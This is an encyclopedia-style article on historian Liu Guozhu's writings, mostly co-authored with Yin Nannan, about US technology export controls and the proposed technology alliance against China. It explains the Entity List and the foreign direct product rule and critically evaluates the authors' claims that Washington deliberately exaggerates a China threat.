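# Liu Guozhu on US export controls and technology restrictions against China

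## Liu Guozhu's writings and the US controls they discuss

Liu Guozhu (刘国柱) is a historian of American foreign relations and a professor at Zhejiang University's Center for American Studies in Hangzhou, China. Since 2020, Liu has written articles in Chinese about the US effort to keep China from obtaining advanced technology. Liu wrote most of them with Yin Nannan (尹楠楠), who was a doctoral student at the center in 2021.

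The United States has long used export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to a foreign buyer. During Donald Trump's first administration (2017–2021), it applied them to Chinese technology companies on a new scale and added tariffs, limits on Chinese investment and pressure on allies. Joe Biden's administration remained tough on China but changed parts of the approach. Liu's articles cover these policies into the first months of Biden's term. They predate the broad chip controls of October 2022, so they do not address current policy.

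### A historian of foreign aid turns to technology

The author's note in Yin and Liu (2021), *塑造大国竞争的工具* ("Shaping the Tools of Great-Power Competition"), lists Liu at the Center for American Studies in Zhejiang University's School of Humanities. According to a Zhejiang staff page, Liu received a first degree from Hebei Normal University in 1988 and a doctorate from Nankai University in 2004. Liu became a full professor at Hebei Normal in 2001, moved to Zhejiang's history department in 2006, and also spent a year as a visiting scholar at San Diego State University.

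Before writing about technology, Liu spent years studying how Washington uses civilian programmes as instruments of foreign policy. The earlier publications include a 2005 book on the Peace Corps, the US programme that sends volunteers to developing countries, and papers on Eisenhower's foreign aid and on the National Endowment for Democracy, which funds democracy programmes abroad. The later articles treat technology policy in much the same way, and they draw on government documents more than on legal or economic analysis.

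The 2021 article is certainly by this Liu Guozhu, since it prints the university and the centre beside his name. Its footnotes cite an article on Trump's technology policy by 刘国柱 alone, and another by the same two authors as the 2021 article. These are probably his too, since it would be odd for the article to cite a namesake working on the same narrow subject. The staff page is less certain to be his. It matches on the university, the field and the initials "lgz" in its address, but its list of papers ends in 2010, a decade before the technology articles begin.

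### Five articles, one of them by Liu alone

The first paper in the series, 美国国家安全认知的新视阈：人工智能与国家安全 ("A New Horizon in American Thinking on National Security: Artificial Intelligence and National Security"), appeared in the second 2020 issue of 国际安全研究, a journal of international security. Liu is the first author and Yin the second.

Later in 2020, Liu published 特朗普政府技术民族主义论析 ("An Analysis of the Trump Administration's Technological Nationalism") in 美国研究 (*American Studies*), issue 4, pages 45 to 67. It is the only article on the subject that Liu wrote alone. Technological nationalism means tying a country's technological capacity to its security, prosperity and stability, and guarding that capacity against rivals. Much of Liu's explanation of American motives relies on this idea.

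Liu and Yin also wrote about the Trump administration's strategy for 5G mobile networks, of which the Chinese company Huawei was a leading supplier.

Yin is listed first on both 2021 articles. 美国新兴技术治理的理念与实践 ("Ideas and Practice in the US Governance of Emerging Technologies") appeared in the second issue of 国际展望, an international affairs journal, and is about how American governments handle the risks of new technologies. 塑造大国竞争的工具 appeared in the fifth issue of 国际政治研究, a journal of international politics. It is about the Biden administration's plan for what the authors call a "technology alliance", a US-led group of states that would coordinate their rules on technology transfer, investment and standards. These are Liu's latest accessible writings on the subject, though later newspaper columns or interviews may well exist.

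Strictly, only the 2020 article on technological nationalism can be attributed to Liu alone. The rest is joint work, and Yin is the first author of the two 2021 articles, so it would be wrong to quote them as Liu's personal opinion. Yin and Liu cite the 2020 article where they write that Biden wanted to curb the technological nationalism of the Trump years and the habit of treating everything as a security matter.

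### How a licence, a listing and the foreign direct product rule work

Liu's articles do not explain the legal tools behind US export controls. Han and Xiong (2024), in *美国关键和新兴技术出口管制政策走向研判与对策研究*, a Chinese study of where US controls are heading, define technology export controls as trade restrictions that a state imposes for political, economic, diplomatic, scientific or military ends. They describe the US system as a set of complementary tools, including the Entity List, country lists and the foreign direct product rule.

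The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, uses licences to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. To find out whether it needs a licence, an exporter has to establish what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Most exports do not need one. If a licence is required, the company applies to the bureau, which consults other departments and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. A licence requirement is therefore not a legal ban, but it has the same effect if officials refuse nearly every application.

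The case of Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment, shows how the tools build on each other. Before 2019, an American supplier could sell Huawei an ordinary commercial chip without a licence. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive US-controlled items. The supplier could still sell the same chip to another Chinese phone maker, but it now needed a licence to sell it to Huawei, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

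An Entity List entry does not freeze a company's money or stop foreigners from buying its products. Liu Zhikuo and Lu Jingjing (2025), in *美国对华制裁清单的框架体系与运行机制*, combined the sanctions lists that several US departments issued between 1997 and 2024. (Liu Zhikuo is an economist at Fudan University in Shanghai and a different person from Liu Guozhu.) Liu and Lu call the Entity List the main tool of export control and distinguish it from the list of Specially Designated Nationals, which cuts a target off from both trade and finance and also applies to its affiliates. Huawei could still sell phones in 2019, but it had trouble getting the parts to make them.

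For a while, Huawei could get many chips made outside the United States. US rules covered goods shipped from the United States and foreign-made goods whose American content exceeded a set share of their value, usually 25% for sales to China. A chip made in Taiwan to Huawei's own design might contain almost nothing American, but chip factories everywhere depended on American suppliers for some of their machines and design software.

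The foreign direct product rule relies on that dependence to extend US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. In 2020 the Commerce Department widened the rule for Huawei in two steps, first to cover chips that outside factories made to Huawei's designs, and then to cover chips designed by other companies that Huawei wanted to buy. After that, a Taiwanese factory that used the American tools in question needed permission from the US government to fill a Huawei order, even though the seller, buyer and goods were all foreign.

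The rule can cover a chip without a single American part, because it depends on how the factory made the chip. This is why the 2020 change hurt Huawei so much more than the listing alone. Descriptions of the rule are often unclear about this. In an analysis available in Chinese as Huxiu's *美国的对华出口限制，已经失效？* (2026), Chris Clague of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, describes the rule as covering foreign products that contain American hardware, software or intellectual property, but "contain" understates its reach.

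It also explains why third countries minded. Seaman, Bournou and Welles (2020) found that French and European companies were hurt both by Washington's ban on re-exporting American technologies and products and by Beijing's predatory practices. Their report, written for the French Institute of International Relations, includes a case study of the Trump administration's fight with Huawei.

Since 2019, China has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes them, and the first Trump administration asked the Dutch government to stop the sales, according to the analysis that Huxiu carried. US law did not yet cover the sales, and the machines came under the foreign direct product rule only later. This episode is closer to Yin and Liu's interests than the Huawei listing is, because their 2021 article is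 about getting other governments to uphold such restrictions.

### Investment screening and the other measures of 2020

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the current legal basis for the licensing system. It also told the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed control. Separately, a committee of US departments reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block a deal on security grounds. In their legal study *新安全格局下中国技术安全管制立法的检视与完善*, Chen, Chen and Zhang (2023) explain that US law connects export controls with this investment screening, and they recommend a similar connection for China's own controls.

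*A Glance Over the Shoulder* (2021), a review of 2020 by the American law firm McCarter & English, lists US tariffs on national-security grounds, tariffs against unfair trade practices, export restrictions and limits on foreign investment. The Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) adds divestiture orders, licence denials, visa bans and sanctions. It describes the US government as a main driver of the decoupling, with Beijing and private companies also playing active parts.

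The law firm's lawyers wrote that what people often call national security "is more precisely described as techno-nationalism". Liu had used the Chinese equivalent of that term in a title the year before, but the complaint was not just a Chinese one.

Yin and Liu discuss little law in the 2021 alliance article. They name neither Huawei nor the Entity List, and they mention Chinese 5G equipment without going into detail. They are equally brief about a "chip blockade" that Trump began and that made the European Union rethink its own place in the semiconductor industry. They place agreement among allies on export-control standards under investment screening, as a step towards stopping China from getting a technology in one rich country after another has refused it. In US law, export controls and investment screening are separate systems, with separate officials and procedures. Combining them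 does little harm to an argument about strategy, but readers can't learn from the article what each tool does or which ones Washington can use without its allies' consent.

### Reading strategy from documents

Yin and Liu rely on close reading. They say their sources are Biden's speeches and official strategy papers, articles and speeches by his main advisers, and reports by American think tanks close to the Democratic Party. From these they try to establish what Biden kept of Trump's technology policy and what he changed, what ideas and institutions would hold a technology alliance together, and what stood in its way. Neither of the 2021 articles uses trade figures or company data, counts refused licences or lost sales, or follows how any Chinese firm fared.

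This method is common in the field. Han and Xiong do something similar with the reports of one Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An obvious weakness of this method is that think tanks propose a great deal that governments never do. Yin and Liu partly concede this in their conclusion, where they note that the alliance strategy had formally appeared only in think-tank reports, although its main elements were already in official papers.

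They had better grounds than that concession suggests, because the people whose work they cited had just taken office, and officials' earlier writings are a sensible basis for guessing what they will attempt in government. Jake Sullivan, whose 2019 essay with Kurt Campbell they quote, was now national security adviser. Campbell coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the National Security Council. Ely Ratner, whose 2019 Senate testimony and 2020 think-tank report they also use, led the Pentagon's review of China strategy.

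It is a poor way to find out whether the attempt works, which would take evidence from factories, customs records and licence files, particularly from the Chinese side. The 2021 alliance article has very little Chinese evidence. Its footnotes cite only four Chinese works, two of them by Liu or by Yin and Liu. Even the objections to the alliance come largely from Americans and Europeans. The warning that a club of ten or twelve rich democracies would leave out Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, where the authors expect the main digital contest, is quoted from the American scholar Steven Feldstein.

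A Chinese state programme for leading think tanks funded the research, and the article ends by urging Chinese scholars and strategists to pay close attention to the alliance, so it is partly policy advice. The article appeared in the fifth issue of a bimonthly journal, but it lists 4 May 2021 as the access date for its web sources, a little over a hundred days into Biden's presidency.

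## Why the United States restricts technology, according to Liu

Yin and Liu explain the restrictions most directly in their 2021 article on how American governments handle emerging technologies. They reason that technology normally spreads through trade, because a company that buys foreign machines or licenses a foreign design learns from them and may eventually make something similar. This reduces the leading country's advantage. In their view, the United States wants an absolute advantage in technology and gains it does not have to share, so it limits transfers that would otherwise be ordinary business. It presents this policy as a contest between "technology democracies" and "technology autocracies".

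The claim about American aims is more open to question than the claim that trade spreads technology, and its wording varies. In the alliance article, Yin and Liu write that Washington wants to secure an absolute lead in global technology, but also that "relative competitive advantage" has always been a core aim. A country that wants a relative advantage can tolerate a rival's progress as long as its own is faster, but one that wants a lead nobody can challenge has a reason to hold the rival back.

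American officials later moved towards the stronger version. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, such as advanced chips. Cordell Hull, who was acting head of the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2019 and 2020, testified that the chip controls of October 2022 aimed to put Sullivan's statement into effect (Hull 2023, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). This is good evidence for Liu's account of the aim, although a government might want a large lead for military safety as much as for dominance.

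Yin and Liu also summarise a 2020 report by a group under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, which proposed four tests for deciding which technologies to protect: whether the technology's failure would bring down a larger part of the economy, whether a lead in it gives the United States a strong defence against competitors, whether it could directly threaten American security in special circumstances such as war, and whether it speeds up American innovation as a whole. Only the third is plainly about military danger. Schmidt's group advised the government and had no power to set policy, but its tests show how easily competitive advantage enters a discussion of security.

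### Technological nationalism under an ideological banner

Yin and Liu's definition of technological nationalism closely follows one by Alex Capri, who writes in English on trade and technology. Capri also links technology to security, prosperity and stability, and calls techno-nationalism mercantilist behaviour, which treats commerce as a source of state power. The University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *techno-nationalism 科技民族主義* quotes Capri's definition from *The Diplomat* of September 2020.

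By that definition, China practises technological nationalism too. Its government supports domestic technology companies for reasons of security as well as growth. Ashley Feng noted in *China's View of the United States' Expanded Use of Export Controls* (2020), an analysis for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, that the government had also ordered its agencies to remove all foreign computer equipment and software within three years. Many states pursue policies that fit the definition, so meeting it doesn't by itself show that American policy is unusually aggressive.

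In Yin and Liu's view, American technological nationalism differs from the traditional form because it pursues the national interest in the name of ideology rather than openly. In their alliance article, they note that Biden's campaign platform already distinguished technological democracies from technological autocracies and proposed a summit of democracies in response. They also describe two sets of American accusations against China. One concerns security and unfair competition, such as stolen technology, subsidised exports and 5G equipment that could gather information. The other concerns values, including the use of artificial intelligence against human rights and the export of censorship and surveillance tools.

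The idea of a banner has some merit. If the form of government decided who could buy American technology, the United States would treat friendly autocracies much as it treats China, yet it has long sold advanced weapons to Saudi Arabia. But a principle can still affect what a government does even if the government applies it selectively. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police organisations, which did not compete with American companies. The other eight were businesses, including several of China's leading artificial intelligence companies, so either concern for human rights or a wish to weaken competitors could explain why they were listed.

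Liu and Yin's article on Trump's 5G strategy uses the related term "digital protectionism", which ordinarily means shielding a country's digital industries from foreign competition. The term fits 5G networks imperfectly because the United States had no large maker of the radio equipment that Huawei sold. The companies best placed to gain from Huawei's exclusion were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Protectionism better describes the European complaint, reported by Yin and Liu, that Washington stopped European companies from working with China while granting exemptions to American ones. If that happened regularly, it would be hard to explain on security grounds.

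Sun Haiyong, another Chinese scholar of the technology dispute, divides technological nationalism into defensive and offensive forms. Broadly, a defensive policy protects or builds a country's own capacity, and an offensive one tries to hold back another country's. Other Chinese writers make similar divisions. Huang Zhaolong distinguishes strengthening oneself from weakening the other in *特朗普政府时期美国科技战略解析* (2022), an analysis of US technology strategy under Trump. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye class support for American innovation as defensive, and attrition, denial and punishment as offensive, in *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略* (2025), on what they call the "warlike" turn in US technology competition.

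Sun classifies policies by what they do to other countries, whereas Yin and Liu focus more on how a government justifies them. Sun's distinction is easier to apply, since a research subsidy and a refused licence are clearly different even if a government defends both in the name of democracy. Yin and Liu's distinction better explains why Washington uses the language of values, since it needs other governments to cooperate.

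The broader claim about hegemony is common in Chinese scholarship. In *被围困的全球化* ("Globalisation under Siege", 2025), Wu Ying and Shen Wei define "technological hegemonism" in nearly the same words that Yin and Liu use for technological nationalism, and add that it appears when an established technological power suppresses its competitors. Liu's work with Yin is more distinctive in emphasising an ideological cover and in charging that Washington deliberately overstates the danger.

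### Does Washington exaggerate on purpose?

In international relations, securitisation means presenting an economic or scientific question as one of national security, which justifies exceptional measures. Yin and Liu say the planned technology alliance depends on treating technological development as a matter of both security and ideology. Western scholars describe the same process. Bode, Ducci and Lee (2025) write in *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"* that economic and technological interdependence is portrayed in the technology dispute as a security threat, a sharp change from the economic engagement Washington had favoured since the Clinton administration.

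Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, the main scholars who developed the idea of securitisation in the 1990s, studied how leaders persuade an audience to accept emergency measures, and left aside whether the danger was real. A government can securitise a real danger, so Yin and Liu need separate evidence that Washington exaggerates this one.

They also argue that Washington exaggerates knowingly. They reject the milder explanation of misperception, in which officials sincerely misjudge another country's strength or intentions.

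Their own alliance article makes this hard to accept. In it, Yin and Liu write that a "strategic anxiety" hung over the United States in the Trump years. They also say that the Trump administration judged China's progress from imagined scenarios and political considerations, and that this was bound to produce biased or even entirely wrong conclusions. Officials who reach wrong conclusions this way may well believe them. Yin and Liu do give one sign that the alarm was selective. Quoting their earlier article, they complain that the administration unreasonably left many uncontrollable risks of new technologies out of its policy. But anxiety could also lead a government to worry about China's technology while neglecting the dangers of its own.

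The alliance article makes its clearest claim of intent about a proposal that the United States work with its allies Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, France and Australia to collect evidence on technology transfer. Yin and Liu interpret the proposal as a way to plant a lasting "mistaken perception" of a China threat. But in the words they quote, the proposal calls for reliable data and analysis and a shared body of empirical knowledge. The governments might not have used the data fairly, but nothing in the quoted words suggests that its writers thought the threat was false.

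Other Chinese scholars think the American fear is real. Huang writes of a "technology-strategy anxiety" and recalls that in September 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the top US military officer, said it was no exaggeration to say that the country was in a new Sputnik moment. (The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 shocked Americans into spending heavily on science.) Huang also cites Robert Manning of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who attributed the changes in US technology policy to fear of China's technological strength.

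Cai Cuihong and Yu Dahao explain Trump's China policy psychologically in *以心观政* (2026). In their model, Trump already held distorted beliefs about China, emotional reactions to pressure at home and abroad intensified them, and government decision-making reinforced them further. They argue that this led to a trade war and a technology war that structural rivalry alone does not explain. Cai also co-wrote the 2025 article that attributes US policy to fear of losing hegemony. The two accounts are compatible, because a president can want to preserve American dominance and also misjudge how much China threatens it. The psychological account is harder to reconcile with Yin and Liu's dismissal of misperception.

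### The missile gap and the four committees

Yin and Liu cite history as evidence of intent. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy used the charge in the 1960 presidential campaign. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead.

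The episode shows that a false alarm can be useful to candidates and armed services, but it is weak evidence of deliberate deception by the US government. Intelligence on Soviet missiles was poor, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made it worse by exaggerating how many weapons he had. President Eisenhower, who had some of the best information, doubted that the gap existed and tried to calm the public. The alarm came largely from his critics, some of whom probably believed it.

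The other parallel is a series of four pressure groups, each called the Committee on the Present Danger. The first formed in 1950 to support rearmament against the Soviet Union. The second formed in 1976 to campaign for a harder line on the Soviet Union, the third in 2004 to focus on terrorism, and the fourth in 2019 to focus on China. This parallel supports Liu's argument better because it shows that some Americans have an established way of organising public alarm. The second committee was also influential, as many of its members took posts in Ronald Reagan's administration.

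But these were private groups whose members wanted to change government policy, often because they thought officials were too complacent. Strong belief in a danger is an ordinary reason to join such a group. The history makes it sensible to be suspicious when Americans announce another overwhelming threat, but showing that officials were deceiving the public about China would require knowing what they believed in private.

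### The military case for the controls

Yin and Liu also note that Washington has a more conventional security motive. It wants to limit an arms race in emerging technologies. This motive can coexist with a wish for dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, reduces a real danger while leaving the recognised nuclear powers with an advantage. If a leading state restricts others' access to a technology while developing its own weapons with it, other countries will reasonably suspect that it cares more about winning the race than about preventing one. Still, once Yin and Liu accept that an arms race is a danger worth limiting, they can't treat the whole security argument as a cover for hegemony.

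American officials put the military argument more strongly. Hull points to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state moves technology from civilian companies and laboratories to the armed forces. An exporter who sells a chip or a machine to a civilian buyer in good faith may have no reliable way of knowing where it will end up. Hull says this is one of the hardest problems in export control because the line between civilian and military organisations is often unclear. On this view, a control that covers ordinary commercial goods may be a reasonable response to the way China organises its defence industry, and the damage to Chinese companies is a side effect of the policy.

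There is some evidence for this. Hull recounts that the United States has largely barred arms sales to China since the suppression of the 1989 protests, and that in 2007 it began to require licences for certain goods intended for military use there. China was then much further from challenging American leadership in technology. In April 2020, when Hull was in office, the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to military users and to more kinds of goods, with a presumption that it would refuse licences. The same rule applied to Russia and to Venezuela, which was not a technological rival. The government justified the 2022 chip controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for autonomous weapons systems, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

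Hull also says that officials nearly always list a company for something it has already done, even though the regulations allow them to act on future risk. A government trying to stop every promising competitor would have less reason to wait until a company had done something.

Other parts of the testimony support Liu's view. Hull describes Entity List entries over human rights, China's activities in the South China Sea and the theft of trade secrets, so the list serves purposes beyond keeping technology from the army. Hull also holds that "if the call is a close one, national security must always win". This is close to what *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism*, published by the Washington think tank New America, calls techno-nationalism, the belief that security should overrule other interests in technology policy. The paper argues that such thinking distorts American policymaking. Feng also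 wrote that Washington had expanded its controls to protect its technological edge and to change China's behaviour.

The military argument also has no obvious limit. Nearly every advanced technology has some military use, and a richer, more innovative China could afford a stronger army regardless of what it bought from abroad. Taken far enough, the argument would justify holding back the whole Chinese economy, which is much the same policy that a desire for hegemony would produce.

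### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Because China's technology and its armed forces improved together, the timing of the controls is weak evidence of why the United States imposed them. Licence files would be more useful. If the aim is to limit military danger, officials should approve sales to civilian buyers whose use of the goods they can check, and refuse the same goods to buyers with military ties. If they refuse both, even where inspection works well, that would support Liu's explanation. The files could also help test the European complaint by showing whether officials allowed American suppliers to make sales that they denied to foreign ones.

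Japan was a democracy and an ally that posed no military threat when its chipmakers overtook the American industry in the 1980s. The United States still pressed Japan into an agreement on the chip trade in 1986 and imposed tariffs the following year. A wish to stay ahead explains these measures, rather than military danger or ideology. But Washington did not try to cut Japanese chipmakers off from American equipment, as it later did with Chinese ones, so the military threat from China is probably part of the reason it has treated China more severely.

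None of this would prove that officials exaggerate knowingly. To prove that, historians would have to compare public warnings with the intelligence assessments officials were reading at the time, as they eventually could with the missile gap. Most of the relevant documents on China are still secret, so the charge of deliberate exaggeration is the least secure part of Yin and Liu's account. The rest of their argument does not need it, because a government that sincerely overestimates a rival may restrict technology just as severely.

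## How the tools changed from Trump to Biden

Yin and Liu argue that Biden kept Trump's aim but changed the methods. In their 2021 alliance article, they write that the new administration took over the hard line on Chinese technology, the language of national security and the wish to hold back China's progress. They cite Biden's first foreign-policy speech as president, which named China as the most serious competitor, and the interim security guidance of March 2021, which described China as the only competitor able to combine economic, diplomatic, military and technological power in a lasting challenge to the international system. Biden also had some Republican support, including a letter from 23 Republicans urging him to work with allies on technology. In April 2021 a Senate committee approved the Strategic Competition Act by 21 votes to 1, although the bill never became law.

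Yin and Liu finished their research in May 2021, and events over the next few months supported their case for continuity between Trump and Biden. In June, as Huang recounts, Biden strengthened a Trump order barring Americans from investing in companies linked to the Chinese military, and applied it to 59 Chinese entities. The Commerce Department listed another 12 in November. If anything, the continuity goes back further than Yin and Liu suggest. Jon Bateman's 2022 report for the Carnegie Endowment traces the new American techno-nationalism to Barack Obama's second term.

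Former officials partly agree. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 of them for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment (2026) study. Biden's officials thought Trump had left them a sharper awareness of China but little strategy, and the study describes their technology policy as a more systematic version of earlier efforts. Chivvis and Hsia warn that their interviewees may have flattered themselves, which makes the admission of continuity more credible, since officials rarely gain by crediting their predecessors.

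### From full decoupling to a small yard

Yin and Liu see the main change as a move from full to selective decoupling. They say Trump's administration was so preoccupied with espionage and illegal technology transfer that it tried to cut China off completely. Biden's advisers considered this unrealistic and expensive. American laboratories depend on foreign researchers, and banning joint work in a field where another country leads would deny the United States access to the best research. It could also drive talented scientists to third countries. American companies also still wanted Chinese customers.

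"Full" decoupling overstates what Trump did, so policy changed less from Trump to Biden than the change of label implies. Some people in the Trump administration wanted full decoupling, and Trump said in June 2020 that it remained an option. But in January of that year his administration had signed a trade deal under which China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services, and in 2018 it had lifted a ban that nearly closed ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment. Even in April 2022, Bateman judged that officials had used most of their restrictive powers to only a small fraction of their potential.

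The new label was "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙). The yard holds the few technologies that directly affect national security and core competitiveness, the fence is the strict controls around them, and everything outside is open to trade and research with China again. Yin and Liu credit the phrase to Samm Sacks of New America, who used it in 2018, and say that Sullivan, Ratner and the US Chamber of Commerce, among others, took up and refined the idea. Robert Gates, Obama's defence secretary, had already called in 2010 for higher walls around fewer, more critical items.

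Yin and Liu expected Biden to adopt the "small yard, high fence" principle, and he did, at least in name. Lin Cheng-yi (林正義) of Academia Sinica in Taipei notes in *拜登的「小院高牆」關鍵科技管制將延續* (2024) that Sullivan used the phrase when he presented the National Security Strategy in October 2022.

They connect this selectivity with a change in how Washington judged risk. They say Trump's officials let politics override the facts, whereas Biden promised to base decisions on scientific assessment. A sober assessment would show that the United States was still ahead in most fields, and a government that believed this would have less reason to block everything. In artificial intelligence, China led only in particular areas such as facial recognition, according to a 2020 report by a group around the political scientist Susan Shirk.

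But the evidence for the change is thin. Yin and Liu rely mainly on a presidential memorandum of 27 January 2021 on scientific integrity, which concerned political interference with government scientists in general and did not set rules for export licences. They seem to know this, since they call the emphasis on science a political posture that was good for Biden's reputation and add that political considerations still mattered a lot.

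### Four tests for what belongs in the yard

Yin and Liu take their criteria for what belongs in the "small yard" from a report by the China Strategy Group, headed by Eric Schmidt. The report proposed four tests: chokepoint, competitive moat, wartime security risk and acceleration of innovation. According to Axios' *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021), the group's 15 members wrote in their private capacities and included a Google quantum engineer and the head of the data company Scale AI. The Geneva Observer's *An ambitious US plan to confront China's tech dominance* describes the members as well-connected technologists, investors and academics invited by Schmidt and Jared Cohen, a former State Department adviser. The group's report circulated in the new Biden administration.

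Yin and Liu do not apply the tests to any particular technology. Advanced chipmaking equipment is a useful example because it looks like the easiest case.

Chipmaking equipment passes the chokepoint test, since a factory that loses its lithography or etching machines stops making advanced chips, and the makers of phones, cars and servers soon run short. Yin and Liu translate "chokepoint" as 卡脖子, literally "seizing by the neck", the usual Chinese term for being cut off by foreign suppliers. The test is about protecting the American economy, but the translation emphasizes that the same machines can be withheld from China. Harithas and Schumacher, in *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, the Chinese version of a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explain that production of advanced chips depends on a supply chain concentrated in the United States and a few allied countries.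 This concentration allowed Washington to use export controls against China.

The equipment makers also have an advantage over newcomers, who would need many years to learn how to build such machines. That advantage is only partly American, because Applied Materials and Lam Research are American but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese.

Wartime risk is harder to judge. The test is whether something directly threatens American security, and a lithography machine does not do so itself. It makes chips, some of which may guide a missile or train a military AI system, though many weapons work well with older chips that older machines can produce. The equipment would fail the test if an official read "directly" strictly, but would pass if the official also counted the chips and what they go into.

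The last test, on innovation, could support an export control or count against it. Faster chips help nearly every science, which is a reason to restrict exports of the machines that make them. But American equipment makers fund their research partly from sales to China, so banning those sales could slow the innovation the ban was meant to protect.

It is unclear how many of Schmidt's four questions a technology must satisfy, or which matters most. Electricity and the internet belong in the yard by the first and last. The questions also apply to whole technologies, whereas a licensing officer has to decide about particular machines. GZERO Media's *Biden tightens China's access to chips one last time* reports that the controls of December 2024 applied to 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools. Schmidt's questions would have been of little help in choosing those 24.

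### An alliance to hold up the fence

If the United States refuses to sell a Chinese company a certain laser and a German company then sells it a similar one, the refusal loses an American supplier a sale and does China little harm. Yin and Liu describe the technology alliance as meant to solve this problem.

The members would start by collecting evidence on how technology reaches China, including through transfers they regard as forced or illegal. Yin and Liu saw this proposal as an attempt to spread a false idea of a China threat. It also has a practical purpose, because governments will not agree on which transfers to stop if they disagree about which technologies are leaking.

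With shared evidence, they could agree on which technologies to restrict and use the same standards to screen Chinese investments and license exports. They would also share intelligence. In the example, Germany would also refuse to export the laser.

The next part of the plan is joint technical standards, which determine what equipment works together. Companies whose methods become the standard have an advantage over those that have to adapt. The American proposals include building democratic values into international standards and keeping China and Russia from writing the rules of the digital age. A government could support this part without restricting any sales to China.

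Finally, members would need compensation. Yin and Liu stress that an alliance based only on shared values would be fragile, because each member would lose Chinese customers and Chinese products that are often cheaper and quicker to arrive. The United States would therefore export more technology to members, lower its own barriers to them and pay for joint research, though it is unclear whether this would be enough.

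The smallest version, the T-10, would consist of the United States, France, Germany, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Finland and Sweden. The T-12 would add India and Israel. Both lists leave out the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The T-12 could not have blocked China's access to chipmaking equipment by itself, which suggests that its designers chose members more for their standing as technological democracies than for their place in any one supply chain.

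Yin and Liu contrast this plan with Trump's unilateralism, but they again overstate a real difference. In *新冠肺炎疫情与美国对华战略竞争的深化* (2020), a study of how the pandemic deepened US competition with China, Zhao Minghao (赵明昊) describes Trump's administration as already improving a mechanism for "multilateral action on sensitive technologies" and building an "allied innovation base". Trump's officials wanted allied help and often tried to get it by threats. According to Huang, they used American security guarantees to press European governments to drop Huawei.

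Biden relied more than Trump on standing bodies with other countries. In March 2021 the leaders of the United States, Japan, India and Australia set up a working group on critical and emerging technology, and that September the United States and the European Union held the first meeting of their Trade and Technology Council. Neither was the T-10 or T-12, and neither could require its members to adopt a common list of controls.

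### A fund that came before Biden

In their earlier 2021 article, on the governance of emerging technologies, Yin and Liu cite the Multilateral Semiconductors Security Fund as evidence of Biden's approach. But according to the U.S. Code, the provision for the fund comes from the annual defence act of 1 January 2021, which became law 19 days before Biden took office. Congress passed the act over Trump's veto, so the fund is not good evidence of either president's approach.

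The law only authorised the Treasury to set up the fund, and required an explanation to Congress if the Treasury did not. The fund could spend money only after Congress had appropriated it and the State Department had reached an arrangement with partner governments. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed, gave the State Department $500 million over five years for similar work.

The terms of the fund support Yin and Liu's description of the alliance as a bargain in which a country would get help with secure chips in return for copying American controls. Before making an arrangement, the secretary of state must ensure that each partner's policy on licensing chip technology for China is "substantively equivalent" to the American one. The secretary must also promote common investment screening and seek contributions from the partners. These terms were already law when Biden took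 office, which strengthens Yin and Liu's case for continuity and weakens their case for a new approach.

The alliance article also misattributes the report by Shirk's group. Yin and Liu ascribe it to experts under a "China task force" of the US Congress, but the task force was private, and their own footnote gives the publisher as the Center on U.S.-China Relations, part of the Asia Society, a private organisation. Li Zheng (李峥) makes the same mistake in *中美科技竞争，拜登欲换赛道* (2021), a newspaper commentary, although Li also describes the report as coming from outside government. Li believes that this report and the one from Schmidt's group profoundly influenced Biden's technology policy. That may be so, but showing it would require evidence from the administration's decisions, and the supposed link to Congress makes the proposals look more official than they were.

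### Tight outside, loose inside

The governance article also sorts the tools into rigid and resilient measures. Rigid measures (刚性措施) are statutes and administrative controls, such as the Export Control Reform Act and the licence requirements under it. Resilient measures (弹性措施) are adaptable rules and capacities that limit harm and speed recovery. If a country fears losing its supply of a chip, banning exports of the machines that make it would be a rigid measure, and building a second factory at home would be a resilient one.

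Yin and Liu describe the American approach as "tight outside, loose inside" (外紧内松), meaning strict control over technology going abroad and light regulation of the companies developing it at home. This combination makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead, because export controls slow rivals while domestic regulation might slow American companies. It makes less sense as a way to reduce the dangers of the technology itself, because American systems can also be unsafe.

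The alliance article quotes a forecast that Biden's government would also be a more active partner of the domestic technology industry and a stricter regulator of it. Members of the alliance would have faced fewer American barriers in return for raising their own against China, so the United States would have treated a Japanese or German company more like an American one.

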